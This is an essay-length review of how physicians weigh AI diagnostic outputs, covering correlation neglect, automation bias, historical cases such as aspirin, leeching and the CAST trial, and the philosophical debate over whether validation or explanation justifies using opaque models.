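| Probability of disease, starting from 80% | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
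|---|---|---|
| Correct, if errors are independent | 97% | 31% |
| Correct, if errors have a correlation of 0.18 | 93% | 31% |
| Correct, if they always err together | 80% | does not occur |
| With the radiologists' estimated weights | 86% | 65% |

When the AI agrees with the radiologist, she is not confident enough if her errors and the AI's overlap slightly, and too confident if they overlap completely. When it disagrees, she is much too confident in her own diagnosis in either case. In this example, a moderate overlap makes agreement less informative but doesn't change how informative disagreement is. Giving the AI little weight therefore does the most damage when it disagrees with the radiologist.

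Correlation neglect can also make a weakly positive score look like support. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain finding and the model gives this film a score of 0.30. On its own, that score triples the probability. But a radiologist who already sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50 percent might expect a higher score if the finding were real. If so, a score of 0.30 should lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 21.5 percent of readings the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from the one it indicated on its own, and in those readings AI assistance made her estimates worse. The emergency physician should therefore look at the score as well as the word "pneumonia", if someone has checked what the scores mean.

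The reference standard in this experiment was the average opinion of five chest radiologists, who could have made the same mistakes as the participants. The results held up when the standard was constructed in several other ways. The weights also describe a single rule for all cases, so they don't show whether radiologists weighed agreeing predictions differently from disagreeing ones.

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested correlation neglect more directly, and with treatment decisions. At the end of 2025, they asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. The researchers told half of the physicians that the result came from a urine dipstick, which physicians use routinely, and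 the other half that it came from an AI tool. The stated sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 60 percent were the same for both.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and 41 percent less after an AI result. About a third of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7 percent of those with the dipstick. The others responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but gave too little weight to a negative AI result, which was the more informative of the two. Physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to stop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

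In three further cases, every physician saw both the AI result and the dipstick result, which always agreed. Huang and colleagues told some physicians that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result and told the others it had not. If the tool has used the dipstick, a positive dipstick adds no information to a positive AI result. A positive AI result alone justifies raising a patient's chance of infection from 20 percent to 33 percent. An independent positive dipstick of the stated quality would raise it further, to 41 percent.

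The physicians moved their estimates by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the results overlapped. They also prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when a redundant positive dipstick appeared beside the AI tool's unchanged positive result. The prescribing rate was low to begin with because all these patients had weak symptoms, so the increase may not be typical of other patients. More than three-quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick separately, although fewer than 30 percent thought they could interpret it better than the tool.

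So correlation neglect doesn't require much trust in AI. Many of these physicians discounted the tool but still counted its agreement with the dipstick as a second piece of evidence. Telling them explicitly that the results overlapped made no measurable difference. The emergency physician usually has even less information, because nobody tells her which of her findings the model has already used.

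### Automation bias, or following the model when it disagrees

Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, from errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice. When the model disagrees with a physician, automation bias alone would lead the physician to adopt its output, while confirmation bias alone would lead them to dismiss it.

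Physicians in the melanoma experiment kept a wrong diagnosis in 45 percent of the conflicts where the model was right, and gave up a correct diagnosis in 44 percent of the conflicts where the model was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they followed the model in 55 percent of conflicts when it was right, compared with 44 percent when it was wrong. The best physicians were no better at resisting bad advice than the worst. They gave up a correct diagnosis in 12 of 26 conflicts with a wrong model, compared with 6 of 24 for the worst, although these numbers are too small to show that expertise makes physicians more likely to follow bad advice.

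Other experiments have planted errors deliberately. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which pathologists checking labels for dividing cells failed to reject a significant number of false ones. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite work by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI recommendations. They also cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues of erroneous advice from a language model as preliminary evidence that such advice can affect even medically trained people who know about AI. Training in how AI works may therefore not be enough to protect physicians from wrong advice.

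Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who had 25 seconds to decide disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than those who had 10. This is consistent with Rosbach and colleagues' finding that reliance on AI was greater under a timer. Emergency department staff rarely have time to spare.

When the model agrees with her, a physician keeps her diagnosis whether she favours evidence for her own opinion or defers to the machine, so an observer can't tell which of the two biases influenced her. The difference matters for prevention because a remedy for one may not affect the other. Hiding the output until she has recorded her own diagnosis would stop her from simply adopting the model's answer, but it would also give her an opinion to defend.

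### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments used written cases or single images and asked for a second answer after the first. This makes it easy to see who changed their mind, but it may also encourage people to stick with their first answer. A physician who has just entered "melanoma" in a form has committed herself to that diagnosis, and Rosenbacke found signs of both such commitment and confirmation bias. In a hospital where the classifier runs on every film, a physician may see its output before forming an opinion.

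The design also makes it hard to identify why a physician keeps her diagnosis. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates anchoring, which is giving too much weight to an early cue, from confirmation bias, which is selectively seeking and interpreting evidence to suit a hypothesis. If researchers supply all the information at once, as in the melanoma experiment, participants have no further evidence to seek. Mendel and colleagues observed how participants searched for information, but their study didn't involve AI.

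Studies that use written cases can't measure how often errors happen in practice. Researchers often select difficult cases or insert wrong advice, because otherwise they would need thousands of readings to observe a few false confirmations. Participants can't harm a patient by being careless. They also seldom learn the correct diagnosis, so they can't adjust their trust in the model as they might over months of use.

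Some evidence suggests that participants take the task seriously. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were about as accurate as those who had read the same films for real patients, and paying the participants for accuracy made no significant difference. In the Danish experiment, physicians who prescribed more antibiotics in the written cases tended to work in clinics that prescribed more of them to real patients. However, the AI tool in that experiment was hypothetical, and physicians might respond differently to one they had used for a year.

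Clinicians may also ignore an output that matches their expectation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) interviewed six intensive care teams and had 25 physicians think aloud while they worked through sepsis cases on paper with several kinds of AI information. How useful the physicians found a piece of information depended partly on whether it added to what they already knew. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that clinicians often complain about systems that alert them to patients they are already worried about. A physician who finds such an output useless will not be falsely reassured by it.

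The most important effect of a match would be that the emergency physician decides not to order a CT scan she had been about to order. Huang and colleagues came fairly close to measuring this by asking physicians after each result whether they would send the urine for further testing, but their main results concern beliefs and prescriptions. To measure it directly, researchers could have physicians write down the tests they plan to order, show the output to a random half of them, and compare the tests the two groups then order.

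## Aspirin, hirudin and other treatments used before their mechanism was known

Physicians used treatments that nobody could explain long before opaque models existed, and they were often as confident in the ones that failed as in the ones that worked. Philosophers who defend opaque models often cite aspirin, which worked. Leeching was at least as popular in its day but far less effective.

### Aspirin

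In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported in *An Account of the Success of the Bark of the Willow* that powdered willow bark cured agues, recurring fevers that were often malaria. He had tasted the bark by chance about six years earlier, and its bitterness reminded him of Peruvian bark, an established remedy for agues. Willows also grow in damp places, where agues were common, and according to a maxim of the time, remedies lie close to the causes of disease. He gave the powder to about fifty people over five years and wrote that it failed only in a few long-standing cases.

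Stone started with small doses, and he didn't bleed or purge his patients first, so nobody could credit those treatments with a recovery. But he had no untreated patients for comparison, and agues often went away by themselves. Wood (2015), in *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, estimates that salicylates, the active ingredients, made up about 2 percent of the powder. By Wood's figures, a full day of Stone's doses contained about 0.4 grams of salicylates, little more than the drug in one ordinary aspirin tablet, so some of the fevers probably went down for other reasons.

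Stone was also wrong about why the bark worked. He concluded that it had all the properties of Peruvian bark, but Peruvian bark contains quinine, which kills the malaria parasite, while the salicylates in willow bark only lower the fever. Every fever that fell seemed to confirm both his remedy and his theory. The only sign of a difference was that when willow bark failed, mixing in some Peruvian bark stopped the fever. He took this to mean that willow bark was sometimes a little weaker.

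More than a century passed between Stone's powder and the modern drug. Chemists extracted salicin from willow bark in the 1820s, and Charles Gerhardt made a form of acetylsalicylic acid in 1853. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, described a pure version on 10 August 1897, although Wood thinks Arthur Eichengrün, who directed Hoffmann's work, had produced it earlier. Bayer tested the drug on animals and began selling it as Aspirin in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. Bayer's chemists had added an acetyl group to salicylic acid to spare the stomach. That group later turned out to be crucial to how aspirin works, as *Metabolic-Hydroxy and Carboxy Functionalization of Alkyl Moieties in Drug Molecules* explains.

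Vane and Botting (2003) write that little was known about the real mechanism of aspirin before 1971. By then people had been taking it for pain and fever for seven decades. They had some reason to, because relief comes quickly and a patient can take the drug repeatedly and compare days with it to days without it. These comparisons provide rough evidence of outcomes and don't require knowing the mechanism.

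John Vane identified aspirin's mechanism in *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* (1971). Aspirin blocks an enzyme that the body uses to make prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Platelets, the blood cells that clump to start a clot, use the same enzyme to make a substance that promotes clumping. Aspirin disables the enzyme for the rest of the platelet's life, so the blood clots less easily.

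When researchers ran the decisive trial of aspirin for heart attacks, they already knew why it might help, but nobody knew whether a daily dose, started during the attack, would save lives. Aspirin is a precedent for using an unexplained drug to treat pain and fever, but not to treat heart attacks.

The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988), randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to a month of low-dose aspirin or placebo. Half of each group also received streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Physicians enrolled a patient only if they were uncertain whether the treatment was right for that patient. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4 percent) had died of vascular causes, mainly heart attacks, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo (11.8 percent).

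Aspirin prevented about 24 deaths per 1,000 patients. This is a large benefit, but no physician could have noticed it in her own practice, because among 40 patients she would have seen about four deaths with aspirin instead of five without it.

Knowing the mechanism helped the group choose a dose of aspirin. Taking 40 milligrams a day eventually blocks the platelet enzyme almost completely, but the group gave 160 because it wanted a strong effect on the first day. For streptokinase, reasoning from the mechanism would have led physicians to withhold a useful treatment. Animal experiments suggested that dissolving a clot might help only in the first few hours. Earlier trials in patients suggested otherwise, so the group accepted people up to 24 hours after the pain began. Among those who entered between 5 and 24 hours, streptokinase still reduced the odds of vascular death by 17 percent.

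Outcome counts can also mislead people who search them for what they expect. To show this, the ISIS-2 group divided its patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and very helpful for everyone else. The same trial also seemed to show that aspirin didn't help people with diabetes, and the group considered that result about as weak as the star-sign one. A physician who already doubted aspirin for diabetics could have read it as confirmation. A hospital that splits a model's test results by age, ward and scanner will also find groups in which, by chance, the model seems to fail.

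Many healthy people later took aspirin, although ISIS-2 had not tested whether they should. In the ASPREE trial, published in 2018, about 19,000 mostly healthy older people took low-dose aspirin or a placebo for nearly five years. Aspirin did not significantly reduce heart disease and stroke, and it increased serious bleeding by more than a third. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that people aged 60 or over not start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke.

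Aspirin acts on platelets in the same way in a healthy person as in a patient with a heart attack, but the first has much less to gain. Suppose it prevents a fifth of deaths. Among 1,000 people with a 12 percent risk of dying, it saves 24, and among 1,000 people with a 1 percent risk, it saves 2. Both groups run the risk of bleeding. Each stage in the drug's history answered a different question:

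| Stage | Does it work? | For whom? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, 1763 | Fevers fell, but with no comparison group | People with agues | Wrong theory |
| Bayer's drug, 1899 | Relieved pain and fever | People with pain, fever or inflammation | Unknown |
| Vane, 1971 | No new evidence | No new evidence | Blocks the production of prostaglandins |
| ISIS-2, 1988 | About 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 | People with a suspected heart attack | Already known: platelets clump less |
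| ASPREE, 2018 | No clear benefit, more bleeding | Healthy older people | Same mechanism |

Knowledge of aspirin's mechanism also encouraged drug companies to develop harmful drugs. The enzyme that aspirin blocks has two forms, COX-1 and COX-2, and the stomach lining contains COX-1. Companies therefore designed drugs that block only COX-2, expecting them to relieve pain without hurting the stomach. As Wood recounts, these drugs increased heart attacks and strokes, and most of them left the market. Blood vessels seem to use COX-2 to make a substance that prevents clots, while platelets mainly use COX-1 to make one that promotes them, so blocking only COX-2 upsets the balance. This explanation is just as plausible as the original reasoning for the drugs.

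### Leeches and hirudin

European physicians applied leeches for centuries because the practice fitted their theory of disease. They believed that an imbalance of four bodily fluids, or humours, caused illness, and that a leech restored the balance by removing excess blood. *Leeches and the Legitimizing of Folk-Medicine*, by Mittal and Balwit, describes how popular leeching became in nineteenth-century France. The physician François Broussais reportedly prescribed 30 leeches to every new patient, whatever the diagnosis, and by 1827 the country was importing 33 million leeches a year.

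Physicians who bled patients, with leeches or a lancet, could fit almost any result to their theory. If a patient recovered, they credited the bleeding, and if he didn't, they concluded that they had taken too little blood and bled him again, according to *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, a review from April 1836. Patients with pneumonia often did breathe more easily soon after losing blood, and the reviewer thought this explained why physicians in every era and country had bled them.

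The review is about the work of Pierre Louis, a physician at the Pitié hospital in Paris, who realised how deceptive this relief could be. A young man with pneumonia came to the hospital within a day of falling ill, and the staff bled him until he fainted. By the next day his pain had eased and his expression was normal, and many people on Louis's ward round thought the disease was gone. But his chest sounds showed that the disease had spread, and he began to recover only on the ninth or tenth day.

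Louis wanted physicians to count. He objected to descriptions of a symptom as more or less frequent, because one physician might mean twenty cases in a hundred and another eighty. In his numerical method, physicians recorded every case in detail, grouped similar cases and compared the numbers. He applied it to 78 patients with pneumonia, all previously healthy, and sorted them by the day on which physicians first bled them:

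| | First bled on days 1–4 | First bled on days 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Died | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
| Average length of illness among survivors | 17½ days | 20 days |

These counts leave out one of the 28 deaths. Survivors bled early were ill for slightly less time, but far more patients died in the group bled early. Louis called this result "frightful, and in appearance absurd". He suspected that age was partly responsible, since that group included nearly twice as many people over fifty.

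There are other reasons not to conclude that early bleeding killed people. Patients first bled on the fifth day or later had already survived the first four days. Even if timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Louis also had no patients who went without bleeding. Still, his counts gave very little support to many physicians' belief that prompt bleeding could stop pneumonia outright, and he concluded that the power of bleeding was very limited.

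Other physicians looked at Louis's figures and kept their opinion. In a second series of 29 patients, physicians took more blood at each bleeding, and only four patients died. Louis attributed the better results to an antimony compound that these patients also received. A reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* thought it obvious that more vigorous bleeding worked better. The two series differed in several ways, so no one could tell from the figures who was right.

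For centuries, patients recovered after leeching and bloodletting as physicians expected, but this was almost no evidence that the treatments worked, because many patients recover from pneumonia anyway. In Louis's two series, 75 of 107 patients got better, so a physician who expected bleeding to cure pneumonia would have been right about 70 percent of the time. But he didn't know how many would have recovered without it. If the number is the same, each recovery has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a thousand recoveries together. Similarly, a classifier that returned "pneumonia" for every shadow on a chest film would often match the emergency physician's diagnosis, but the matches would give her no evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

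Leeches do contain a powerful drug, although Broussais and his colleagues didn't know about it. John Berry Haycraft found in 1884 that leech extract stops blood from clotting. Carl Jacoby named the active substance hirudin in 1904, according to *Pharmacological Activities and Mechanisms of Hirudin and Its Derivatives*, or in 1905, according to Mittal and Balwit. In the 1950s Fritz Markwardt purified it and showed that it blocks thrombin, an enzyme that blood needs to form clots. Mittal and Balwit date the discovery of the mechanism to after 1984, when Johannes Dodt and his team published hirudin's complete amino acid sequence. The dates for the mechanism differ partly because people use the word both for what hirudin blocks and for how it attaches to thrombin, which researchers could describe only decades later.

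*Anticoagulants* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that physicians used hirudin, heparin and the vitamin K antagonists (which include warfarin) before they understood how these drugs worked and before anyone had tested their overall benefit in randomised trials. Early users therefore lacked good outcome evidence as well as a mechanism.

Hirudin is an anticoagulant that keeps blood flowing while a leech feeds. This has nothing to do with balancing humours, so its discovery doesn't show that Broussais was right. But it does give surgeons a reason to use leeches after they reattach a finger, when blood may enter through the arteries but fail to drain through the veins. Mittal and Balwit cite a review of 277 published cases of reconstructive surgery in which leeches helped to save 78 percent of the tissue. They concede that controlled studies are lacking but consider the figure credible because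 of what is known about hirudin. That knowledge is a good reason to run a trial, but we can't use it to work out how much of the tissue would have survived without leeches, or how many failures went unpublished.

Physicians also couldn't work out a safe dose of hirudin just from knowing that it blocks thrombin. By 1988 manufacturers could produce it without leeches, and in the early 1990s researchers compared this recombinant hirudin with heparin in patients who had had a heart attack or were at immediate risk of one. In 1994 they stopped three trials, GUSTO IIa, TIMI 9A and HIT-III, because too many patients suffered serious bleeding, including bleeding in the brain. They resumed two with lower doses, and serious bleeding became less common, but hirudin was hardly more effective than heparin. Knowing the mechanism did help chemists develop later drugs, such as bivalirudin, which the US regulator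 approved in 2000, according to *The Effects of Warfarin and Direct Oral Anticoagulants on Systemic Vascular Calcification*.

### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

In the 1980s cardiologists had a plausible theory about why some patients died suddenly after a heart attack. A damaged heart often produces extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. They reasoned that suppressing the extra beats should save lives. Several drugs could do this, including flecainide, which the US regulator had approved in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*).

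Researchers began to test the theory in 1987 in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). They enrolled patients who had frequent extra beats after a heart attack and first made sure that one of the drugs suppressed the beats in each patient. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the trial's safety board discovered, to its surprise, that more patients were dying on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the researchers stopped both drugs. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final totals after an average of 10 months. By cause, the deaths were:

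| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient before the comparison began. A cardiologist who checked the heart tracing after prescribing one of them would have seen what she expected, and she probably would not have learned from her own patients that the drugs were dangerous. The drugs caused about one additional death per 20 patients over ten months, which would have been hard to notice because some patients die after a heart attack anyway. Non-fatal problems that might have warned her, such as fainting, were no more common on the drugs than on placebo. When the researchers published the results, they still didn't know why the drugs increased deaths.

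The number of extra heartbeats is an intermediate measure, which physicians can observe sooner than the outcome patients care about. A model's diagnostic accuracy is another. A classifier that reads chest films correctly may not help patients if, for example, it mostly finds disease that physicians would have found in time anyway.

Philosophers disagree about what CAST proves. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, Howick and others think it shows that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence for clinical decisions. Holman replies that it can't support such a general conclusion, because the pharmaceutical industry's financial interests had badly distorted the research. That may explain why so many physicians accepted the theory. But physicians could find out that it was wrong only by comparing deaths, no matter who had promoted it, and a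 company can distort statistics as well as theories. CAST therefore supports the narrower claim that a plausible mechanism and a visible effect on it are not enough to show that a treatment helps patients.

CAST was also limited to patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years, so it provided no direct evidence about people with, say, a thickened heart muscle but no heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that physicians wrongly extended the result to many other kinds of heart disease. As with aspirin, physicians had good evidence about one group of patients and assumed that it applied to others.

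### Successful and forgotten treatments

Outcome evidence can justify using a treatment that nobody understands, as it did with aspirin for pain. Neither a physician's expectation nor a plausible mechanism can replace that evidence, though a mechanism can help researchers decide what to test and at what dose. If nobody has tested the emergency physician's classifier, its agreement with her gives her a reason to rely on it about as weak as Broussais's reason for prescribing leeches. Validation on patients like hers would give her the kind of reason physicians had for giving aspirin in heart attacks after ISIS-2.

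The treatments remembered for working before anyone could explain them are a biased sample, so they do not show that unexplained treatments usually work. Hofmann (2024) writes in *Artificial intelligence* that practical breakthroughs have preceded explanations in medicine for millennia, citing digitalis, a heart drug whose effects physicians recognised centuries before they understood them. He is right about digitalis, but people remember it and aspirin because physicians still prescribe them, and have forgotten most of the powders and tonics that did nothing.

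Suppose physicians adopt 100 unexplained remedies, of which 10 work. Over the years they abandon 80 of the 90 that don't work and keep all 10 that do. Half of the remaining 20 work. Someone who looked only at those 20 would think that an unexplained remedy has a 1 in 2 chance of working, when the chance for a new one is 1 in 10. A model that a hospital installed last month is like a new remedy, and being unexplained, as aspirin once was, doesn't make it more likely to work.

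The analysis of even a single trial can also leave out evidence of failure. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, in patients with suspected heart attacks. Within six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Yet among the patients still available for testing in the sixth week, only 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias, but the comparison excluded everyone who had died.

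The lorcainide trial took place in 1980, years before CAST, but the company developing the drug abandoned it for commercial reasons and the results did not appear until 1993. Cardiologists therefore went without a possible early warning about similar drugs. If a hospital switches off a disappointing model and doesn't publish its results, other hospitals will hear about the model mainly from those that kept it.

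## Whether validation is enough or an explanation is also needed

Physicians could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they had good reason to give it before anyone knew how it worked. Philosophers disagree about whether good test results can justify using an opaque model in the same way. Holm divides them into two camps. On the validation view, a clinician may use a model's output once the model has passed the kinds of tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the explanation view, she may use it only if she also has an explanation of why the model produced it.

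Suppose a good study found that the emergency physician's classifier was correct for nine in ten patients like hers. People who think validation is enough would let her count "pneumonia, 0.91" as evidence straight away. Critics would first want an explanation such as a heat map, a copy of the X-ray with colours over the areas that most affected the output. A heat map is a post hoc explanation because a separate method produces it after the model has given its answer.

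### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London published an influential defence of validation in 2019. As his critics summarise it, among them Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, so physicians often can't explain why a treatment works, and the explanations they do give are often wrong.
2. A careful test, preferably a randomised trial, can establish that a treatment works without any explanation.
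3. Researchers can put an opaque model through the same kind of test.
4. So physicians may use a model that has passed, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where an engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because she knows nearly all the forces that matter. Physicians seldom know that much, and acting on an incomplete theory has sometimes harmed their patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, because they believed that taking out more tissue would keep the cancer from returning. In later trials, smaller operations worked as well. Psychiatrists, however, have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works.

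London also thinks that insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. Suppose an opaque model is right for 92 of 100 patients and an interpretable one for 88. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model accepts four more errors per 100 patients, so the explanations have to prevent at least four errors to make up for it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models without evidence of such a benefit a "lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*).

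A model can pass an accuracy test and still be dangerous to act on. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. These predictions were accurate because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some who most needed intensive care. Testing the model against recorded deaths would not have exposed the danger, because its predictions matched the records. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

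Defenders of validation can rightly reply that accuracy was the wrong thing to test, since a trial that let the model guide admissions and then counted deaths would have exposed the problem. But some patients might have died in that trial, and inspecting the model was safer. The developers needed to understand once, before anyone used the model, what general patterns it had learned, although the case doesn't show that physicians need an explanation of every output.

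Durán and Jongsma defend opaque models with a different argument. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the classifier's output, the physician needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the classifier correctly, and she usually can't follow its workings either. A third program that explained the second would have the same problem. They conclude that an explanation moves the opacity without removing it, and that confidence has to come from evidence outside the program.

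Their computational reliabilism, which earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations introduced, names four kinds of such evidence, or reliability indicators:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions, and its results with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or only an artefact of the model, such as an oversimplification.
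- **A history of implementations.** This includes the unsuccessful ones.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists assess the system and approve or reject it.

Durán and Jongsma add transparency as an indicator but are inconsistent about it. They write that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, and later that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

Grote objects that the indicators are too vague to use. Nobody has worked out how accurate or robust a medical model must be to count as reliable. The formal definition requires only that a reliable process be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that got lucky. By that standard, a classifier that was right 60 percent of the time might count as reliable because its predecessor was right only 55 percent of the time.

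The expert indicator also needs care, because specialists may approve a classifier for agreeing with them. In that case, treating their approval as further evidence counts the same matches twice and adds no evidence about outcomes. The same problem arises with a history of implementations that records how satisfied the users were.

Even a model that did well on every indicator would not determine what a physician should do. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a reliable model detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Two physicians both put safety first. One starts antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for a symptom because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both believe the output but disagree about which harm to risk, and a description of the model's inner workings would not help them decide. Durán and Jongsma therefore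 reject part of the validation view as Holm states it, but they want to add deliberation about harms and values rather than an explanation of the model.

### The case for explanation

Holm's own argument starts from the patient's part in the decision:

1. Where a patient's values matter to a decision, physician and patient should make it together, using shared information.
2. A patient can't take part properly without knowing the reasons for a recommendation.
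3. If the recommendation comes from an opaque model, only an explanation of the output can supply those reasons.
4. So for decisions of this kind, validation is not enough.

Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her physician can list the side effects and say the system has been accurate, but can't explain why it ranked this operation above the alternatives, which is probably the first thing she will ask. Holm doesn't extend the argument to every decision, and he allows that a model's tested reliability may sometimes be enough.

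The third premise is the weak one. Durán and Jongsma answer that the patient needs to understand the treatments, including their risks and how they fit her priorities, and that a physician can explain these without explaining the software. They agree that a system threatens her autonomy if it offers only one option, but a fully transparent system could also offer only one. Grote thinks that charts of a model's variables would burden patients, and would rather they learn in general terms how the model works, from the physician or a consent form.

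This reply is more convincing for diagnoses than for treatment rankings. A system that ranks treatments may put a longer life above a more comfortable one, and a patient who would choose otherwise needs to know that. But the system's makers could tell her this without explaining any individual output.

When a model's output matches the physician's diagnosis, she can already give reasons for that diagnosis. For example, an emergency physician can tell her patient about his fever, his cough and the shadow on his lung, and add that the software's output agrees. She would mislead him only if she made that agreement sound like stronger evidence than it is.

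Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that a physician should normally not use a diagnosis from an opaque model because she can't explain it. He takes from the American Medical Association's code of ethics that physicians owe their patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and he claims that such care requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommendation. A patient who understands an upsetting diagnosis is less likely to deny it and go without treatment. There is also evidence that patients are more likely to stick with treatment if their physician answers all their questions.

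However, Chan starts from values that include effectiveness, which can count against his position. If an opaque model prevents more wrong diagnoses than explanations prevent refusals of treatment, the duty to provide effective care favours using the model. Chan acknowledges a trade-off between the power of AI and good care but gives no way to weigh them. Patients also may not share his priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to value explanations over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

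Chan allows two exceptions. One is for patients whose condition is so desperate that they have little to lose. The other is what he calls "co-pilot" use, in which the physician can independently confirm the output. He compares this to a spellchecker, which points out an error that the writer can then see for herself.

Even when the physician reached the diagnosis before the model gave it, which looks like an ideal case of co-pilot use, confirming the output independently has to mean getting further evidence, such as a CT scan. A writer can usually recognise the right spelling on sight, but a physician can't tell by looking at a film that a shadow is not a clot. If sharing the model's opinion counted as confirmation, every false confirmation would pass Chan's test. Chan does worry that physicians may become biased towards agreeing with a model, and advises novices not to use one, but he recommends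 asking a colleague only when the physician and the model disagree.

Hatherley and colleagues argue against London by his own standard, patient outcomes. A diagnostic model helps a patient only if it leads a clinician to make a better decision. Clinicians may ignore an opaque model even when it is right. Psychologists call this habit algorithm aversion, and it is most common among experts. A less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore help patients more than an opaque one.

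Suppose physicians on their own are correct for 70 of 100 patients. An opaque model is correct for 90, but they follow it for only 40 percent of patients. If they choose those patients without regard to whether they or the model are correct, they will be correct for 78 (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70). If they instead had a readable model that was correct for 85 and followed it for 80 percent of patients, they would be correct for 82.

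Hatherley and colleagues claim only that nobody can know in advance whether a black-box or a readable model will do better. A defender of validation can accept this and propose experiments that test physicians with each. Readable models may also help less than hoped. Grote cites research in which people found it hard to detect glitches even in quite simple models, because they had too much information to take in. A physician's aversion to using a model is a problem mainly when the model disagrees with her. When its output matches her diagnosis, she is more likely to accept it too easily.

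It may sometimes be unnecessary to choose between an accurate model and an interpretable one. Hatherley and colleagues report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that simple models often perform about as well as neural networks, particularly on tables of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. Chest X-rays are a harder case, although Rudin and a co-author point to image models that became more interpretable without losing much accuracy.

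### How far the comparison with drugs holds

London's third premise is that researchers can test a model as they test a drug, but models differ from drugs in several ways. The first is that a drug is the same in every hospital, while a classifier's input depends on the hospital's equipment. Grote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

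Drugs don't work equally well for everyone either, as the trials of aspirin in healthy people showed. But a drug usually fails in a new place because the patients are different, whereas a model can give the same patient a different output at another hospital because the scanner is different. A software update may also change the model. If the manufacturer has retrained it, the old study tested a version that the physician no longer uses.

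The second difference is what researchers measure. A trial like ISIS-2 counts deaths, while most studies of diagnostic models count correct answers, which are only an intermediate measure, like the extra heartbeats in CAST. Hatherley and colleagues point to a lack of evidence (as of 2023) that even the most accurate models had made patients healthier. London himself asks that researchers evaluate models by what happens to patients, and Grote praises him for it, so a hospital can't use London's argument to defend a model that has only passed a test of accuracy.

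A model affects patients only through what clinicians do with it. Researchers can't hide its output from the physician who is supposed to use it, as they can hide which patients receive the drug in a drug trial. A trial of the model therefore also tests those physicians, their training and their workload, so another hospital may get a different result even with identical scanners.

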